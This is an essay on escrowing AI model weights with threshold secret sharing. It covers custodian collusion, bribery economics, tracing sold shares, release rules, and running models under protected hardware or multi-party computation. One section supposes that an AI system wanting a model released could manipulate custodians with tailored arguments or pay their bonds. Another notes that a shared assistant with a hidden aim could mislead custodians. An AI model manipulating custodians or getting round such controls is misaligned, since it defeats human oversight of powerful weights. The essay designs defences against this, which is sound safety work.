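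For the yearly confirmation, according to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*, a holder typically sends a picture of the share next to a secret phrase that IANA provides. The picture is good evidence that the bag exists, but not that the smartcard inside still works. In 2021 nobody had tested the cards for 11 years, and Davies proposed bringing the holders together every 5 to 10 years to test and replace them.

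Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025), PTI can switch to a new root key if all the modules fail and the share holders are unavailable. Custodians of a deposit have no such fallback, so they should test more often than PTI does.

### When the hardware goes out of production

In April 2023 PTI learned that the maker of its hardware security modules was leaving the business and had no successor product. IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023) explains that the modules could not export the root key to another maker's device. New hardware therefore required a new key, and every system that checks the root zone's signatures had to add it as a trusted key.

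| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | PTI creates a new key in the old modules, and later abandons it |
| April 2024 | PTI creates another key in modules from a new supplier, Thales |
| January 2025 | The new key appears in the root zone, so that other systems can learn it |
| October 2026 | The new key starts signing |
| January 2027 | Planned revocation of the old key |
| Mid-2027 | Planned destruction of the old keys and modules |

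The switch came three and a half years after the supplier's notice. IANA's *Update on Hardware Security Modules and Rollover Plans for the Root* reports that PTI bought extra units of the old model to cover the gap. The withdrawal also forced Verisign, which signs the root zone with its own key, to replace its modules. Verisign's *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update* reports that the company also chose Thales, so the two organisations again depend on one maker.

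Secret sharing makes this problem easier to handle because when one custodian's module nears the end of its life, the other custodians can restore its share directly into a new device from a different maker, without changing the key. This works only while four custodians still have usable shares. Seven modules of the same make and age could fail too close together, so custodians should buy from different makers and in different years.

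Batteries are another reason for caution about hardware security modules. *Replacement of Root KSK Hardware Security Modules* (2015), an ICANN announcement, gave the batteries in the old modules an expected shelf life of ten years, of which the manufacturer guaranteed five. The modules had the highest available security rating. ICANN considers active monitoring the main extra protection at that level. It erases the key if someone tampers with the device, even when the device is switched off, so it needs constant power. ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) calls reliance on long-life batteries a possible single point of failure and opts for the next rating down. A custodian that may leave its share in a safe for ten years should also choose the lower rating, or store the share on steel or paper, which need no power.

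Planned maintenance also tends to run late. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) gives the root key a nominal life of five years, but the first two keys were each used for about eight. ICANN attributes schedule delays to the pandemic and the change of modules. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* now gives three years as the ideal life of a key. If checks on a deposit slipped from every five years to every ten, its risk of loss over 50 years would rise from 2.3% to 12%.

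The switch in October 2026 went well overall. More than 95% of the systems that report which keys they trust had adopted the new key by July. However, *ASUS missed the key* (Niiranen, 2026) describes a one-year-old router that still trusted only the old key, despite running the latest official software. After the switch, it began rejecting valid answers, so some websites and images stopped loading, even though the new key had been public for 21 months. Custodians should therefore not rely on an announcement alone, but keep their old shares until all seven custodians have confirmed that the new ones work, much as PTI keeps the old root key for several months after replacing it.

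### A maintenance schedule

For a 4-of-7 deposit, the following seems a reasonable minimum:

| Task | How often |
|---|---|
| Each custodian confirms that its share is in place and that both named people still work there | Every year |
| Everyone who holds the ciphertext recalculates its hash | Every year |
| Custodians meet to test and renew their shares and rehearse a recovery | Every three years |
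| Custodians replace drives, cards and modules, in different years | Every five years |
| Custodians review the ciphers, software and suppliers | At every meeting |

Hashing each gigabyte of the ciphertext separately, as well as the whole, makes damage easier to repair. If two copies are damaged in different places, the hashes show which gigabytes of each are intact, and these may together make one complete copy.

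At the meeting, the custodians can test whether their shares fit together without revealing the key. They jointly draw one more random curve, this time with an unknown height at x = 0. Each custodian adds its height on this curve to its share and publishes the sum. In the small example, if the random curve were 20 + 5x + 4x², the sums for the original shares would be 89, 49, 39, 59 and 12, which all lie on the curve 62 + 12x + 15x². A custodian whose 3 had turned into a 4 would publish 50 instead of 49, which is not on the curve through the other four sums. Nobody can work out the 42 from the sums, because nobody knows the 20. Each custodian should publish a hash of its sum before anyone reveals a sum. Otherwise, a custodian that had lost its share could calculate its missing sum from the others.

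Rehearsing a recovery with the real key would reassemble the key in one place, so the custodians should use a substitute key. At the first ceremony, the depositor can encrypt a small public model with the same software and split its key among the same seven custodians. At each rehearsal, a different group of four recovers that key, decrypts the small model and runs it on a computer bought that year.

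A rehearsal also tests whether the deposit contains enough to run an old model on new machines. A program built for one type of chip may be useless once that chip is no longer available, so the deposit should include the source code, every library it depends on, and a slow version that runs on an ordinary processor. A plain description of the calculations would let someone rewrite the program from scratch. When a rehearsal fails, the custodians should add the fix to the deposit.

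The schedule also needs a rule for emergencies. IANA starts planning a new set of shares if more than one recovery share is lost. With a 2% yearly chance of loss for each remaining share, the same trigger suits a 4-of-7 deposit:

| Shares already missing | Chance of losing the deposit within a year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005% |
| 1 | 0.015% |
| 2 | 0.38% |
| 3 | 7.8% |

If one share is missing, the custodians can deal with it at the next meeting, unless the same cause might affect other custodians. If two are missing, they should hold an emergency meeting to restore the shares or move them to a new group. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* gives officers about 48 to 72 hours to reach an emergency ceremony, but the custodians of a deposit can take a month. The risk of loss during that month would be only about 0.003%. A suspected theft is more urgent, because renewing the shares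 helps only if it happens before the thief has four of them.

The contracts should also define when a missing share counts as lost, perhaps 60 days after a failed check. Kaminsky's share was missing for months while his family and the bank sorted out access, and the people looking for it had good reason to think it would turn up. If a share turns up after the others have been replaced, its finder should destroy it.

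## Preventing collusion among custodians

Renewing the shares stops a thief who steals them one at a time over many years, but it doesn't stop four custodians under a 4-of-7 rule from agreeing to combine theirs. They can reconstruct the secret anywhere, not just at an official ceremony.

### Why colluders leave no trace

Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024) point out in *Secret Sharing with Snitching* that a depositor cannot detect collusion without listening in on the custodians, let alone prove it to a judge. The colluders don't need to show each other their shares. They can use multiparty computation, in which several people calculate a result together while each keeps their own input secret. Four custodians could recover the key this way, and an investigator who later searched one of them would find nobody else's share.

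An outside buyer makes collusion easier still. *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) describes a hypothetical collector who advertises online, offering $100 for each share. Sellers submit their shares in a disguised form that no court could link to them. One custodian, Bob, reasons that the collector will learn nothing from his share if nobody else sells, and that if many others sell, refusing only loses him $100. The collector can check that the shares lie on one curve before paying. The foundation should give the numbers that let custodians check their own shares only to the custodians, because if it published them, a buyer could check each share separately.

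Custodians may collude for reasons other than money. Some people think that powerful models should belong to everyone, and others that a retired model deserves to run again. The second view is probably more common among people who volunteer to preserve models, so a depositor who recruits only enthusiasts may be recruiting future colluders. Governments may pressure several custodians at once, and a custodian facing prison will not worry much about a contractual penalty. Custodians may also collude unknowingly if someone tells them they are taking part in a rehearsal. Fines and rewards, which work best against bribery, hardly help against this kind of deception.

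### When collusion pays

A simple model of bribery compares what each colluder gains with what it expects to lose:

W / k > c × (B + F)

W is what a buyer would pay for the weights, and *k* is the threshold, so W / k on the left is each colluder's cut. On the right, *c* is the chance of getting caught, B is the penalty, and F is the present value of the fees the custodian would lose. Collusion is profitable if the left side is larger.

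The numbers in this example are illustrative. A buyer would pay $200 million for a new frontier model, and the model's price halves every six months as better ones appear. Each custodian has posted a $1 million bond, which it forfeits if caught colluding. Each also earns $20,000 a year in fees, worth about $667,000 today if the fees continue indefinitely and money earns 3% a year above inflation. A custodian that colludes has a 25% chance of being caught.

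Each custodian's expected loss is then 25% of $1.67 million, or about $417,000. When the model is new, each custodian's cut of the price is $50 million, about 120 times the expected loss.

| Age of the model | Price of the weights | Cut for each of four | Bond needed to deter each custodian |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | $200 million | $50 million | $199 million |
| 1 year | $50 million | $12.5 million | $49 million |
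| 2 years | $12.5 million | $3.1 million | $12 million |
| 3 years | $3.1 million | $780,000 | $2.5 million |
| 4 years | $780,000 | $195,000 | $115,000 |

No university or library would post a bond of $199 million. With a $1 million bond, collusion stops being profitable after about three and a half years. A depositor should therefore wait, if it can, until a model is no longer among the best before placing it in custody. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 about 22 months after releasing it, when a model losing value at this rate would still be worth bribing custodians for.

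The price may not fall so smoothly. If someone releases an equally capable model for free, the deposited one suddenly becomes nearly worthless to a commercial buyer. It could also become more valuable. When the US government's letter led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, an illicit copy would suddenly have been worth more. *Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) suggests that it may be impossible to design good deterrents that withstand such sudden changes. A model that could help someone build a weapon may keep its value to that person long after businesses have lost interest.

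The model also treats each custodian as a single decision-maker, although a buyer would probably approach an employee. An archivist who opens the safe for a bribe risks being fired and perhaps imprisoned, but it is the library that loses the bond. Requiring two people to open each safe would at least force the buyer to corrupt eight people instead of four.

### Tracing shares that custodians sell

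Traceable secret sharing is meant to raise the chance of catching custodians who sell their shares. The scheme by Goyal and colleagues gives each custodian a share in two parts. One part contains a secret that only the custodian knows, so a dishonest depositor cannot fabricate evidence against the custodian. The other contains a secret that only the depositor knows, which helps identify a seller. For a 256-bit key, each share is about 8 kilobytes, which would be easy to store.

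To trace a sale, the depositor needs both the disguised shares and the program that combines them. It might get both if the buyer is an undercover agent, resells them or is arrested.

Boneh, Partap and Rotem (2024), in *Traceable Secret Sharing*, need only the ability to run the program. Suppose custodians 1 and 2 in the earlier 3-of-5 example build their shares into a program and sell it to someone who hopes to find a third share. The program multiplies the third share by a number that depends on all three custodians' positions, including the two hidden ones. An investigator can use this to identify the sellers:

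1. Enter a share of 0 at position 3, and then a share of 1. The program returns 74 and 75, so the multiplier is 1.
2. Do the same at positions 4 and 5. The multipliers are 65 and 81, which are 1/3 and 1/6 modulo 97. (For example, 3 × 65 = 195, which leaves a remainder of 1.)
3. Turn the multipliers upside down to get 1, 3 and 6. These numbers lie on the parabola (x − 1)(x − 2)/2, which is zero at x = 1 and x = 2, the sellers' positions.

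In the real scheme, the positions are long random numbers, so finding one identifies its holder. Each share is twice as long as an ordinary share.

Tracing works only if fewer than *k* custodians are selling their shares. Boneh and colleagues explain that a group that reaches the threshold can recover the secret and sell that instead, which reveals nothing about who the sellers are. For a 4-of-7 deposit, tracing could catch three corrupt custodians looking for a fourth, but not four who already have the key.

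Earlier schemes do not reliably provide even the narrower guarantee. In *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited*, Goyal, Jain and Partap (2025) show that sellers can easily build programs that defeat all the earlier tracing methods, and they propose stronger schemes. In *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes*, Farràs and Guiot (2026) achieve one of the stronger guarantees without assuming that any mathematical problem is hard. They also prove an impossibility result for programs that remember earlier queries, as a seller's online service could.

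In *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*, Boneh, Partap and Rotem describe a related method that can trace a group that has reached the threshold, but only if the group sells a program for decrypting messages. They designed it for systems that encrypt a stream of new messages, where a buyer wants to keep decrypting. Someone who buys a single model needs only one decrypted file, not a decryption program. The method might suit a company that adds several models a year under the same public key, although sellers could still avoid being traced by decrypting each model themselves and sending the buyer the result.

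### Giving colluders a reason to betray each other

Dziembowski and colleagues propose secret sharing with snitching, a scheme aimed at groups that have reached the threshold. Recovering the secret requires an enormous number of hashes, which one computer can calculate quickly but a multiparty computation calculates far more slowly. At least one colluder therefore has to do the work on its own machine, and it can use the record of that work as evidence against another colluder. A judge, which may be a program on a blockchain, then confiscates the accused colluder's deposit. An honest custodian never has such evidence, so the scheme relies on one colluder reporting another.

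The scheme assumes that no single person or close-knit group controls enough shares to reach the threshold, because such a group would have nobody to betray it. It also assumes that colluders cannot compute the hashes jointly. That is reasonable for an auction that ends within days, but colluders in a deposit have decades. At 1,000 joint hashes a second, they would compute about a trillion in 30 years. The designers could require far more hashes than that, since one modern graphics card can compute a trillion in minutes, but they would have to guess how fast joint computation will be in 2050.

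Colluders might also ask a neutral party to do the hashing, so that none of them holds the evidence. Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) present a version that withstands this and no longer requires honest custodians to compute hashes jointly.

*Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Gong, Kate and colleagues, 2025) makes no assumptions about how the custodians collude. Its simplest rule rewards the first custodian to prove that it knows the secret and penalises all the others, so each colluder has to worry that another will report first. With a 4-of-7 threshold, this works if no more than two custodians are malicious, meaning willing to collude even at a loss. If three are malicious, a fourth custodian can join them, report first and collect the reward, while the three custodians who did nothing wrong pay penalties.

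To avoid punishing the innocent, Gong and colleagues replace the plain threshold with a list of permitted groups. With seven custodians, the groups can be 123, 145, 167, 247, 256, 346 and 357. Any two custodians appear together in exactly one group, so if 1 and 4 report, the third colluder must be 5. But in this example the deterrent works only if no custodian is malicious, so a single ideologue could defeat it. The list also makes both loss and exposure of the deposit more likely than under a plain 4-of-7 rule. With the earlier 10% chance of losing each share and 5% chance of compromise, the chance of loss is 0.68% and the chance of exposure is 0.087%.

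Kelkar and colleagues show that colluders can counter rewards for reporting by signing a contract, enforced by a program on a blockchain, under which anyone who reports the others loses a deposit. If the deposits are large enough, the contract can defeat any reward scheme, even one with anonymous reports that identify every colluder.

The foundation can at best make the colluders' contract expensive. Kelkar and colleagues propose a mechanism in which a lone reporter receives a large payment from the custodians' deposits, but nobody gets a reward if two or more colluders report. For the four-year-old model in the table, each colluder's cut is $195,000. If every custodian deposited just over $495,000, which is $300,000 more than the cut, each colluder would have to lock up more than $900,000, three times the difference, to keep the others quiet. The multiple is always one less than the threshold,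 so the method works much better for a network with a threshold in the hundreds. It also takes the deposits of all seven custodians, including the three who did not collude.

Rewarding anyone who can prove they know the key raises another problem for a deposit, because the depositor's computer once held the key. A depositor who kept a copy could give it to one custodian, have that custodian report a collusion that never happened, and split the reward. Kelkar and colleagues leave this problem to future research, but the scheme by Dziembowski and colleagues protects an honest custodian from false accusations, even if the depositor and all the other custodians conspire against it.

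Collusion-deterrent escrow applies the same idea to agents who hold an encrypted message until some condition is met. Mangipudi, Lu and Kate (2021), in *Collusion-Deterrent Threshold Information Escrow*, warn that such agents could open messages early without anyone noticing. Mangipudi's thesis, *Realizing Information Escrows and Efficient Key-Management Using Threshold Cryptography*, describes designs in which a dishonest party loses cryptocurrency if it reveals the data without permission. To protect a deposit this way, custodians would have to lock up cryptocurrency worth more than the weights. The table suggests this is realistic only for older models.

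### Bonds, rewards and secrecy

None of these cryptographic methods seems ready for a deposit that must last for decades, so the foundation will have to rely mostly on ordinary institutional measures.

The simplest penalty is a bond that a custodian loses if it colludes. *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* (Yakira, Grayevsky and Asayag, 2019) builds a framework on confiscating and redistributing such deposits. But a custodian that posts a $1 million bond and could earn 3% on the money elsewhere gives up $30,000 a year, which is more than its fee. The foundation could instead hold back half of each year's fee until the custodian leaves. The bond would then reach about $115,000 after ten years and $269,000 after twenty, by which time the weights should be worth much less. Someone also has to decide whether a custodian has colluded, and a bond won't deter collusion that leaves no evidence.

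Rewarding custodians for reporting an approach is better than rewarding them for reporting a completed theft, because the foundation can still renew the shares before the buyer has four. If each custodian has an even chance of reporting an offer, a buyer who approaches four of them has only a 1 in 16 chance of going unreported. The main drawback is that custodians may invent offers, so the foundation should keep the reward modest and investigate each report.

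The foundation could also make fake offers. If half of all offers came from its own agents, and a custodian who accepted one always got caught, the overall chance of getting caught would rise from 25% to 62.5%. The custodian would also have only a 50% chance of being paid. A genuine buyer would then have to offer about $2.1 million instead of $417,000. Custodians may resent being tested this way, so their contracts should state that it can happen.

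Keeping the custodians' identities secret makes it harder for them to find one another, and for a buyer to find them. But neither outsiders nor the model could then check that the custodians are independent. If the foundation had the only list and then collapsed, nobody would know whom to ask for the shares. The custodians would also have to stop meeting to renew their shares, or hide their identities from one another when they met. A better compromise is to publish the names of the institutions but not the names of the staff who can open the safes or where the shares are kept.

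Rotating custodians gives them less time to build the trust that collusion requires. However, each rotation adds former custodians, who may have kept their old shares and have no future fees to lose. The foundation should therefore keep each custodian's bond for several years after they leave. Rotating every ten years is probably often enough.

Audits can raise the chance of detecting collusion if the shares are in tamper-evident bags, since a custodian cannot read its share without breaking the seal. An auditor can spot a broken seal but not a copy that the custodian made before sealing the bag. An auditor who visits all seven custodians also learns where every share is, so the foundation should divide the visits among several firms.

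Keeping the ciphertext away from the custodians would help here too, since somebody should notice if they ask for 2 terabytes of data.

### Custodians who refuse to take part

Custodians may also fail to produce their shares when they should. *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* (Halpern and Teague, 2004) studies people who must all send their shares at the same moment. Each person's first preference is to learn the secret, and their second is for as few others as possible to learn it.

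Sending a share can help others learn the secret but never helps the sender, who learns it only if enough of the others send theirs. Under a 4-of-7 rule, if exactly three people send their shares, anyone who stayed silent can combine those three with their own and learn the secret, but the three senders cannot. Staying silent is therefore never worse and sometimes better, so nobody sends anything. Repeating the exchange for a fixed number of rounds does not help, because everyone would stay silent in the last round, then in the one before it, and so on back to the first. Halpern and Teague solve this by using chance to decide when the exchange ends. Since nobody knows which round will be the last, anyone who holds back risks ending the process before learning the secret.

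This could matter if several custodians were rival laboratories that wanted the weights for themselves, but most custodians do not want them. *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (Desmedt and Slinko, 2019) considers a secret whose recovery benefits everyone, including those who did not help, while taking part is a burden. If recovery requires four of seven custodians, two outcomes are stable. When exactly four take part, none of them gains by dropping out, because the recovery would fail, and the other three have no reason to join. When nobody takes part, no custodian gains by taking part alone.

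For a deposit, the remedy is to pay custodians more than attending costs them, and to name in advance the four who should come and the order in which the others replace them. The contracts should not punish every refusal, because a custodian who would lose its bond by refusing is a weak safeguard. Desmedt and Slinko argue that a failed recovery can be good for society if the participants refuse because they expect the result to be harmful.

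### An AI that wants the model released

A deposited model can't do anything while it is encrypted, but another AI system might want it released. A later model might care about its predecessor, or a system might want an ally or a capability that newer models lack. The falling prices in the table would give little protection against such a system, because its interest in the model may not depend on what businesses would pay. It could also promise to cover the custodians' lost bonds if it had money or could get someone else to pay.

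In experiments, conversations with language models have changed people's political opinions and weakened their belief in conspiracy theories, and the models have often done at least as well as human persuaders. The participants usually had little at stake, so these results do not show that an AI could talk a librarian into breaking a contract. But an AI could spend years trying, and send each of the seven custodians arguments tailored to them. If it had a 10% chance of persuading each one independently, it would have a 0.27% chance of persuading at least four, and if it had a 30% chance with each, that would rise to 13%. The real risk could be higher, since an argument that persuades one custodian may well persuade the others.

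An attacker could also obtain shares by impersonating a custodian. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of his colleagues. Custodians should not treat a familiar face or voice on a screen as proof of identity. They should confirm every request through a contact method they arranged in person, and hand over or use a share only when they are in the same room.

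| Safeguard | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|
| The 4-of-7 threshold | Whether to use their shares |
| Keeping shares offline in a safe | Whether to open the safe |
| Two people to open each safe | Whether the first person's reason is genuine |
| Meeting in person | Whether the others are who they claim to be, and whether someone has misled them |
| A fixed waiting period | Whether an emergency justifies skipping it |
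| Bonds and penalties | Whether the evidence proves collusion |

However persuasive the AI is, it must convince at least four custodians, because three cannot recover the weights with their shares. Secret sharing does not enforce waiting periods or rules about meetings, so four custodians who are convinced that they are doing the right thing can ignore them. The custodians should agree beforehand that no argument they hear in private, even a true one, justifies acting outside the formal release procedure, and that they will tell the others about every private attempt to persuade them.

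Custodians may also ask an AI assistant whether a request looks genuine or what their contract allows. If all seven use the same assistant, a fault or hidden aim in it could mislead them all. The independence test should therefore have a row for AI assistants, with the same limit of two custodians per assistant.

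## Deciding when to release, run or destroy the model

Any four custodians can decrypt a 4-of-7 deposit on any day they choose. The calculation that recovers 42 from the shares 60, 3 and 65 doesn't use a date, a court ruling or a reason for release, so it gives the same answer whether the depositor closed twenty years ago or is still selling the model. The release conditions exist only in the contracts, and the custodians have to apply them.

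### A date, an event or a judgement

A fixed date is the easiest condition to check, but the depositor has to choose it without knowing whether the model will be harmless by then, or still on sale. Cryptography can't reliably enforce a date. A time-lock puzzle hides a secret behind a calculation that must be done one step at a time, so adding computers doesn't speed it up. In 1999 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest published one that he expected to take about 35 years. A programmer, Bernard Fabrot, solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing. Anyone who can factor the large number used in this kind of puzzle can also take a shortcut. RSA encryption relies on the same problem being hard.

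A verifiable event, such as the dissolution of the depositor, which anyone can look up in a company register, adapts better to circumstances. But a company can dissolve while its model is still in use, for example when it merges into a larger company. It can also stop all work and remain on the register for decades.

Custodians who use their own judgement can take all of this into account. But they also become targets for lobbying and lawsuits, and some, such as librarians, have no special ability to tell whether an old model could help someone make a pathogen.

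### A buyer who objects

Suppose the contracts allow release "if the depositor fails", and the depositor files for reorganisation in 2031. A buyer takes over the business, including the original weights. It writes to all seven custodians that the depositor has not failed, that the weights are its most valuable trade secret, and that it will sue anyone who releases them. The foundation, which owns the deposited copy, thinks that bankruptcy counts as failure. Three custodians agree with the buyer. The other four agree with the foundation, and together they have enough shares to release the weights that week.

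Clearer contracts would have avoided the argument over the word "fails", but each of the simple rules can still go wrong:

| Rule | What happens in 2031 | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Release on 1 January 2045 | Nothing | The buyer deletes its copy in 2033, or is still selling the model in 2045 |
| Release when the depositor dissolves | Nothing, if the company survives under its new owner | The new owner deletes its copy and the company never dissolves |
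| Release when four custodians think the depositor has failed | Release, followed by lawsuits | The buyer was looking after the model well |

The most important consideration for preservation is whether anyone else still has the model, and the custodians can test that. At the first ceremony, before creating the key, the depositor's computer generates ten random numbers, puts each one in front of the weights and hashes the combined data. The foundation keeps the numbers and hashes secret. Years later, it can send the buyer one of the numbers and ask for the matching hash, which the buyer can calculate only if it has the complete original files. Each number can be used only once, so ten are enough for a test every five years for 50 years.

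The contracts could give the buyer 90 days to pass this test and take over the promise to preserve the model. If the buyer does both, the deposit stays sealed. If it refuses or fails, the custodians can proceed. They need not publish anything, and could instead give the weights to an archive that must keep them secret while they have commercial value.

When the facts are unclear, waiting is safer than releasing the model. With yearly checks, a five-year lawsuit adds only about 0.003% to the chance of losing the deposit, whereas nobody can reverse a wrongful release. A sensible rule would therefore start the release process only after a specific event, such as a failed test after two years without public service. Four custodians would then have to agree, after about six months' public notice. A set date can usefully prompt a review of the deposit, but it should not trigger release by itself.

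### Handing over the weights

The simplest way to use the deposit is to meet, combine four shares on an offline computer, decrypt the file and give the recipient a copy. But anyone who controls that computer can steal the key, and the recipient keeps the weights permanently.

Threshold decryption removes the first of these risks. As NIST describes the general method, the parties use a key that they hold in shares without ever reconstructing it. The depositor has to prepare for this by encrypting the AES key under a public key whose private half the custodians share. In the small example from earlier, the private key is 42 and the public key is 25, which is 16 to the power of 42 modulo 389. If the AES key is 10, the procedure is as follows, with all arithmetic modulo 389:

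1. The depositor picks a random number, 5, and publishes 16 to the power of 5, which is 221. It also raises 25 to the power of 5, which gives 169, multiplies 10 by 169, and publishes the result, 134.
2. To decrypt, custodians 1, 2 and 3 each raise 221 to the power of their own share. They get 208, 278 and 361.
3. Anyone can cube the first result, divide by the cube of the second and multiply by the third. The answer is 169.
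4. Dividing 134 by 169 gives 10.

Nobody has learned the private key, 42, but whoever carries out the last step learns 10, which decrypts the weights. Joint decryption therefore keeps the private key secret but doesn't protect the weights once someone can read them. Keeping the private key secret is valuable for a company with fifty models under one public key, because the custodians can release one and keep the other 49 sealed. If there is only one model, the secrecy of the private key no longer matters once that model has been decrypted.

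The custodians could also decrypt the file jointly, so that nobody ever assembles the AES key. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, invite proposals for this but classify ciphers such as AES as poorly suited to threshold methods. A 2-terabyte file contains 125 billion AES blocks. Decrypting it would take about four years at a thousand blocks a second, or about 35 hours at a million.

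Quantum-resistant versions are still in development. By October 2026, NIST had listed 60 preview proposals, including several for threshold decryption, such as Adamas and THQC, but had not confirmed deadlines for the full submissions. A depositor who wants joint decryption today must choose between older public-key methods whose safety is doubtful and new ones that few people have examined.

### Running the model without releasing it

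Custodians may want to let researchers query the model without giving them a copy. They could run it in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose memory stays encrypted so that even the computer's owner should not be able to read it. The chip also signs a statement identifying the program it has loaded, which is called attestation. Each custodian could check that statement remotely and send its share only if experts have reviewed the program and it never outputs the weights.

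Confidential computing slows a language model only slightly if configured well. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a slowdown of 1 to 3% for well-configured models and 30 to 40% for badly configured ones. They work for a vendor, Confidential.ai, and did not test whether the protection holds. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found a slowdown of 4 to 8% on an older Nvidia chip.

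The protection has already failed against someone who can open the computer. The Hacker News (2025) describes an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between processor and memory. The researchers extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with those keys can also defeat Nvidia's version and run AI programs without any protection. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue a fix.

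SecurityWeek points out that the attack requires physical access to the machine, but whoever hosts the model has that access. A dishonest host could forge an attestation and collect four shares from custodians who thought they were sending them to a sealed chip. The custodians should instead bring their shares in person to a machine they bought and guard together, and treat the chip's protection as an additional safeguard.

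They should also avoid sharing the machine with anyone else. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes an attack that corrupts a graphics chip's memory to read another user's data, and its tests include copying a language model's weights from a program running on the same chip.

RAND (2024) recommends developing a tamper-proof device, like a hardware security module, that can run a model but has no way to output its weights. RAND knew of no existing example. It also suggests physically limiting how much data can leave the machine, for example to 5% of the size of the weights per year. A single continuous conversation at 100 tokens (words or parts of words) a second would produce about 12.6 gigabytes a year, or 0.6% of a 2-terabyte model. At that rate, smuggling out a copy of the model compressed to a quarter of its size would take 40 years. The limit would not stop someone from training an imitation on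 the model's answers.

Outsiders would also want to know that the archive is running the promised model and not a cheaper one. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports a prototype, completed by October 2026, that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights.

Secure multi-party computation does not rely on a chip. The custodians keep the weights in shares and calculate the model's answers together. For some steps, each custodian can work alone. To double a secret weight of 42, custodians 1, 2 and 3 each double their own share modulo 97 and get 23, 6 and 33. The usual sum, 3·23 − 3·6 + 33, gives 84. Other steps require the custodians to exchange messages. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) attributes the heavier overhead per step to operations other than simple sums and products, and notes that the size of language models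 increases the total.

That total is still enormous. The survey *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that the PUMA system took about five minutes to produce each token from a model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, a 300-token answer takes 25 hours. If the time grows in proportion to the model's size, a trillion-parameter model would need about 12 hours for each token. PUMA also assumed that its three parties would follow the instructions honestly.

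Newer systems are faster, but their tests mostly use small models. *FuseFSS* (2026) processes 128 tokens with BERT-large, a 2018 model with about a third of a billion parameters, in three seconds. Each run uses 2.4 gigabytes of traffic and 37 gigabytes of fresh key material. In tests on tiny networks, *Federated Inference* (2026) found that four parties took roughly two to four and a half times as long as two, not counting delays between distant sites. *SecureRouter* (2026) calls the computation such methods require prohibitive, which seems right for a large deposited model.

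| Method | Who can copy the weights | Speed afterwards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the key and hand over the weights | The recipient, and anyone who steals the key | Normal | No control after the handover |
| Threshold decryption | The recipient | Normal | No control after the handover |
| Protected hardware | Nobody, if the chip holds | 1 to 8% slower | Physical attack by the host |
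| Multi-party computation | Nobody, unless four custodians collude | Minutes or hours per token | Too slow for large models |

Protected hardware in a jointly guarded room is the most practical choice for research on an old model, but it is not safe enough for a model whose theft would be catastrophic.

### When the custodians cannot or will not act

If *n* − *k* + 1 custodians don't take part, only *k* − 1 remain, which is one too few. The next table uses a guessed 30% chance that each custodian will be unreachable, under a court order or unwilling when the time comes, and treats the custodians as independent.

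| Rule | Custodians needed to release | Custodians needed to block or destroy | Chance of deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-7 | 3 | 5 | 2.9% |
| 4-of-7 | 4 | 4 | 13% |
| 5-of-7 | 5 | 3 | 35% |
| 6-of-7 | 6 | 2 | 67% |
| 5-of-9 | 5 | 5 | 9.9% |

Destroying the model takes as many custodians as blocking its release or use, but only blocking can be reversed, because a custodian who refuses can later agree. In the 3-of-5 example, if custodians 1, 2 and 3 erase their shares, the remaining shares, 52 and 61, fit every possible secret from 0 to 96. The ciphertext still exists, but no one can decrypt it.

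Destroying the deposit is also easier than releasing it. Four custodians can release it only if they have the ciphertext and some way to combine their shares, but they can destroy it just by shredding their shares, without ever meeting. The other three might not find out until the next yearly check, when it would be too late to restore anything.

Deputies and a list of replacements should cover most absences, but one dishonest participant can also halt some threshold methods. Brandão and Peralta accept such methods when availability is not critical. In a deposit it is critical, so the custodians need software that identifies whoever caused the failure and lets the others try again with a replacement.

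Conflicting court orders are harder to deal with. Suppose a New York court forbids the London trust company to hand over its share, while an English court orders it to deliver the share to the foundation. In many common-law countries, someone holding property that several people claim can deliver it to a court and let the claimants argue there. That would protect the trust company, but if four custodians did the same in one country, its courts would hold enough shares to decrypt the model. The contracts should instead let a custodian under conflicting orders keep its share sealed and step aside for the next one on the list. If fewer than four custodians are free to act, they all wait until four are.

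A custodian may also refuse because it thinks release would be wrong. The contracts should protect a custodian that gives written reasons for refusing, and require outside experts to review the refusal within a fixed period. They should not protect a custodian that demands money for its cooperation, because under a 5-of-7 rule any three custodians could block reconstruction of the weights until they were paid.

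### The security case against the deposit

A deposit may be a bad idea even if the cryptography works, because it gives up some of the advantage of keeping the weights centralised. RAND advises keeping weights in a small number of centrally managed places and giving no outside service access to them. It warns that thieves can take the weights from less secure copies, however well the main system is protected. In a later report, RAND says weights have an advantage over research ideas because they can be centralised on secured servers, while ideas spread through conversations and documents.

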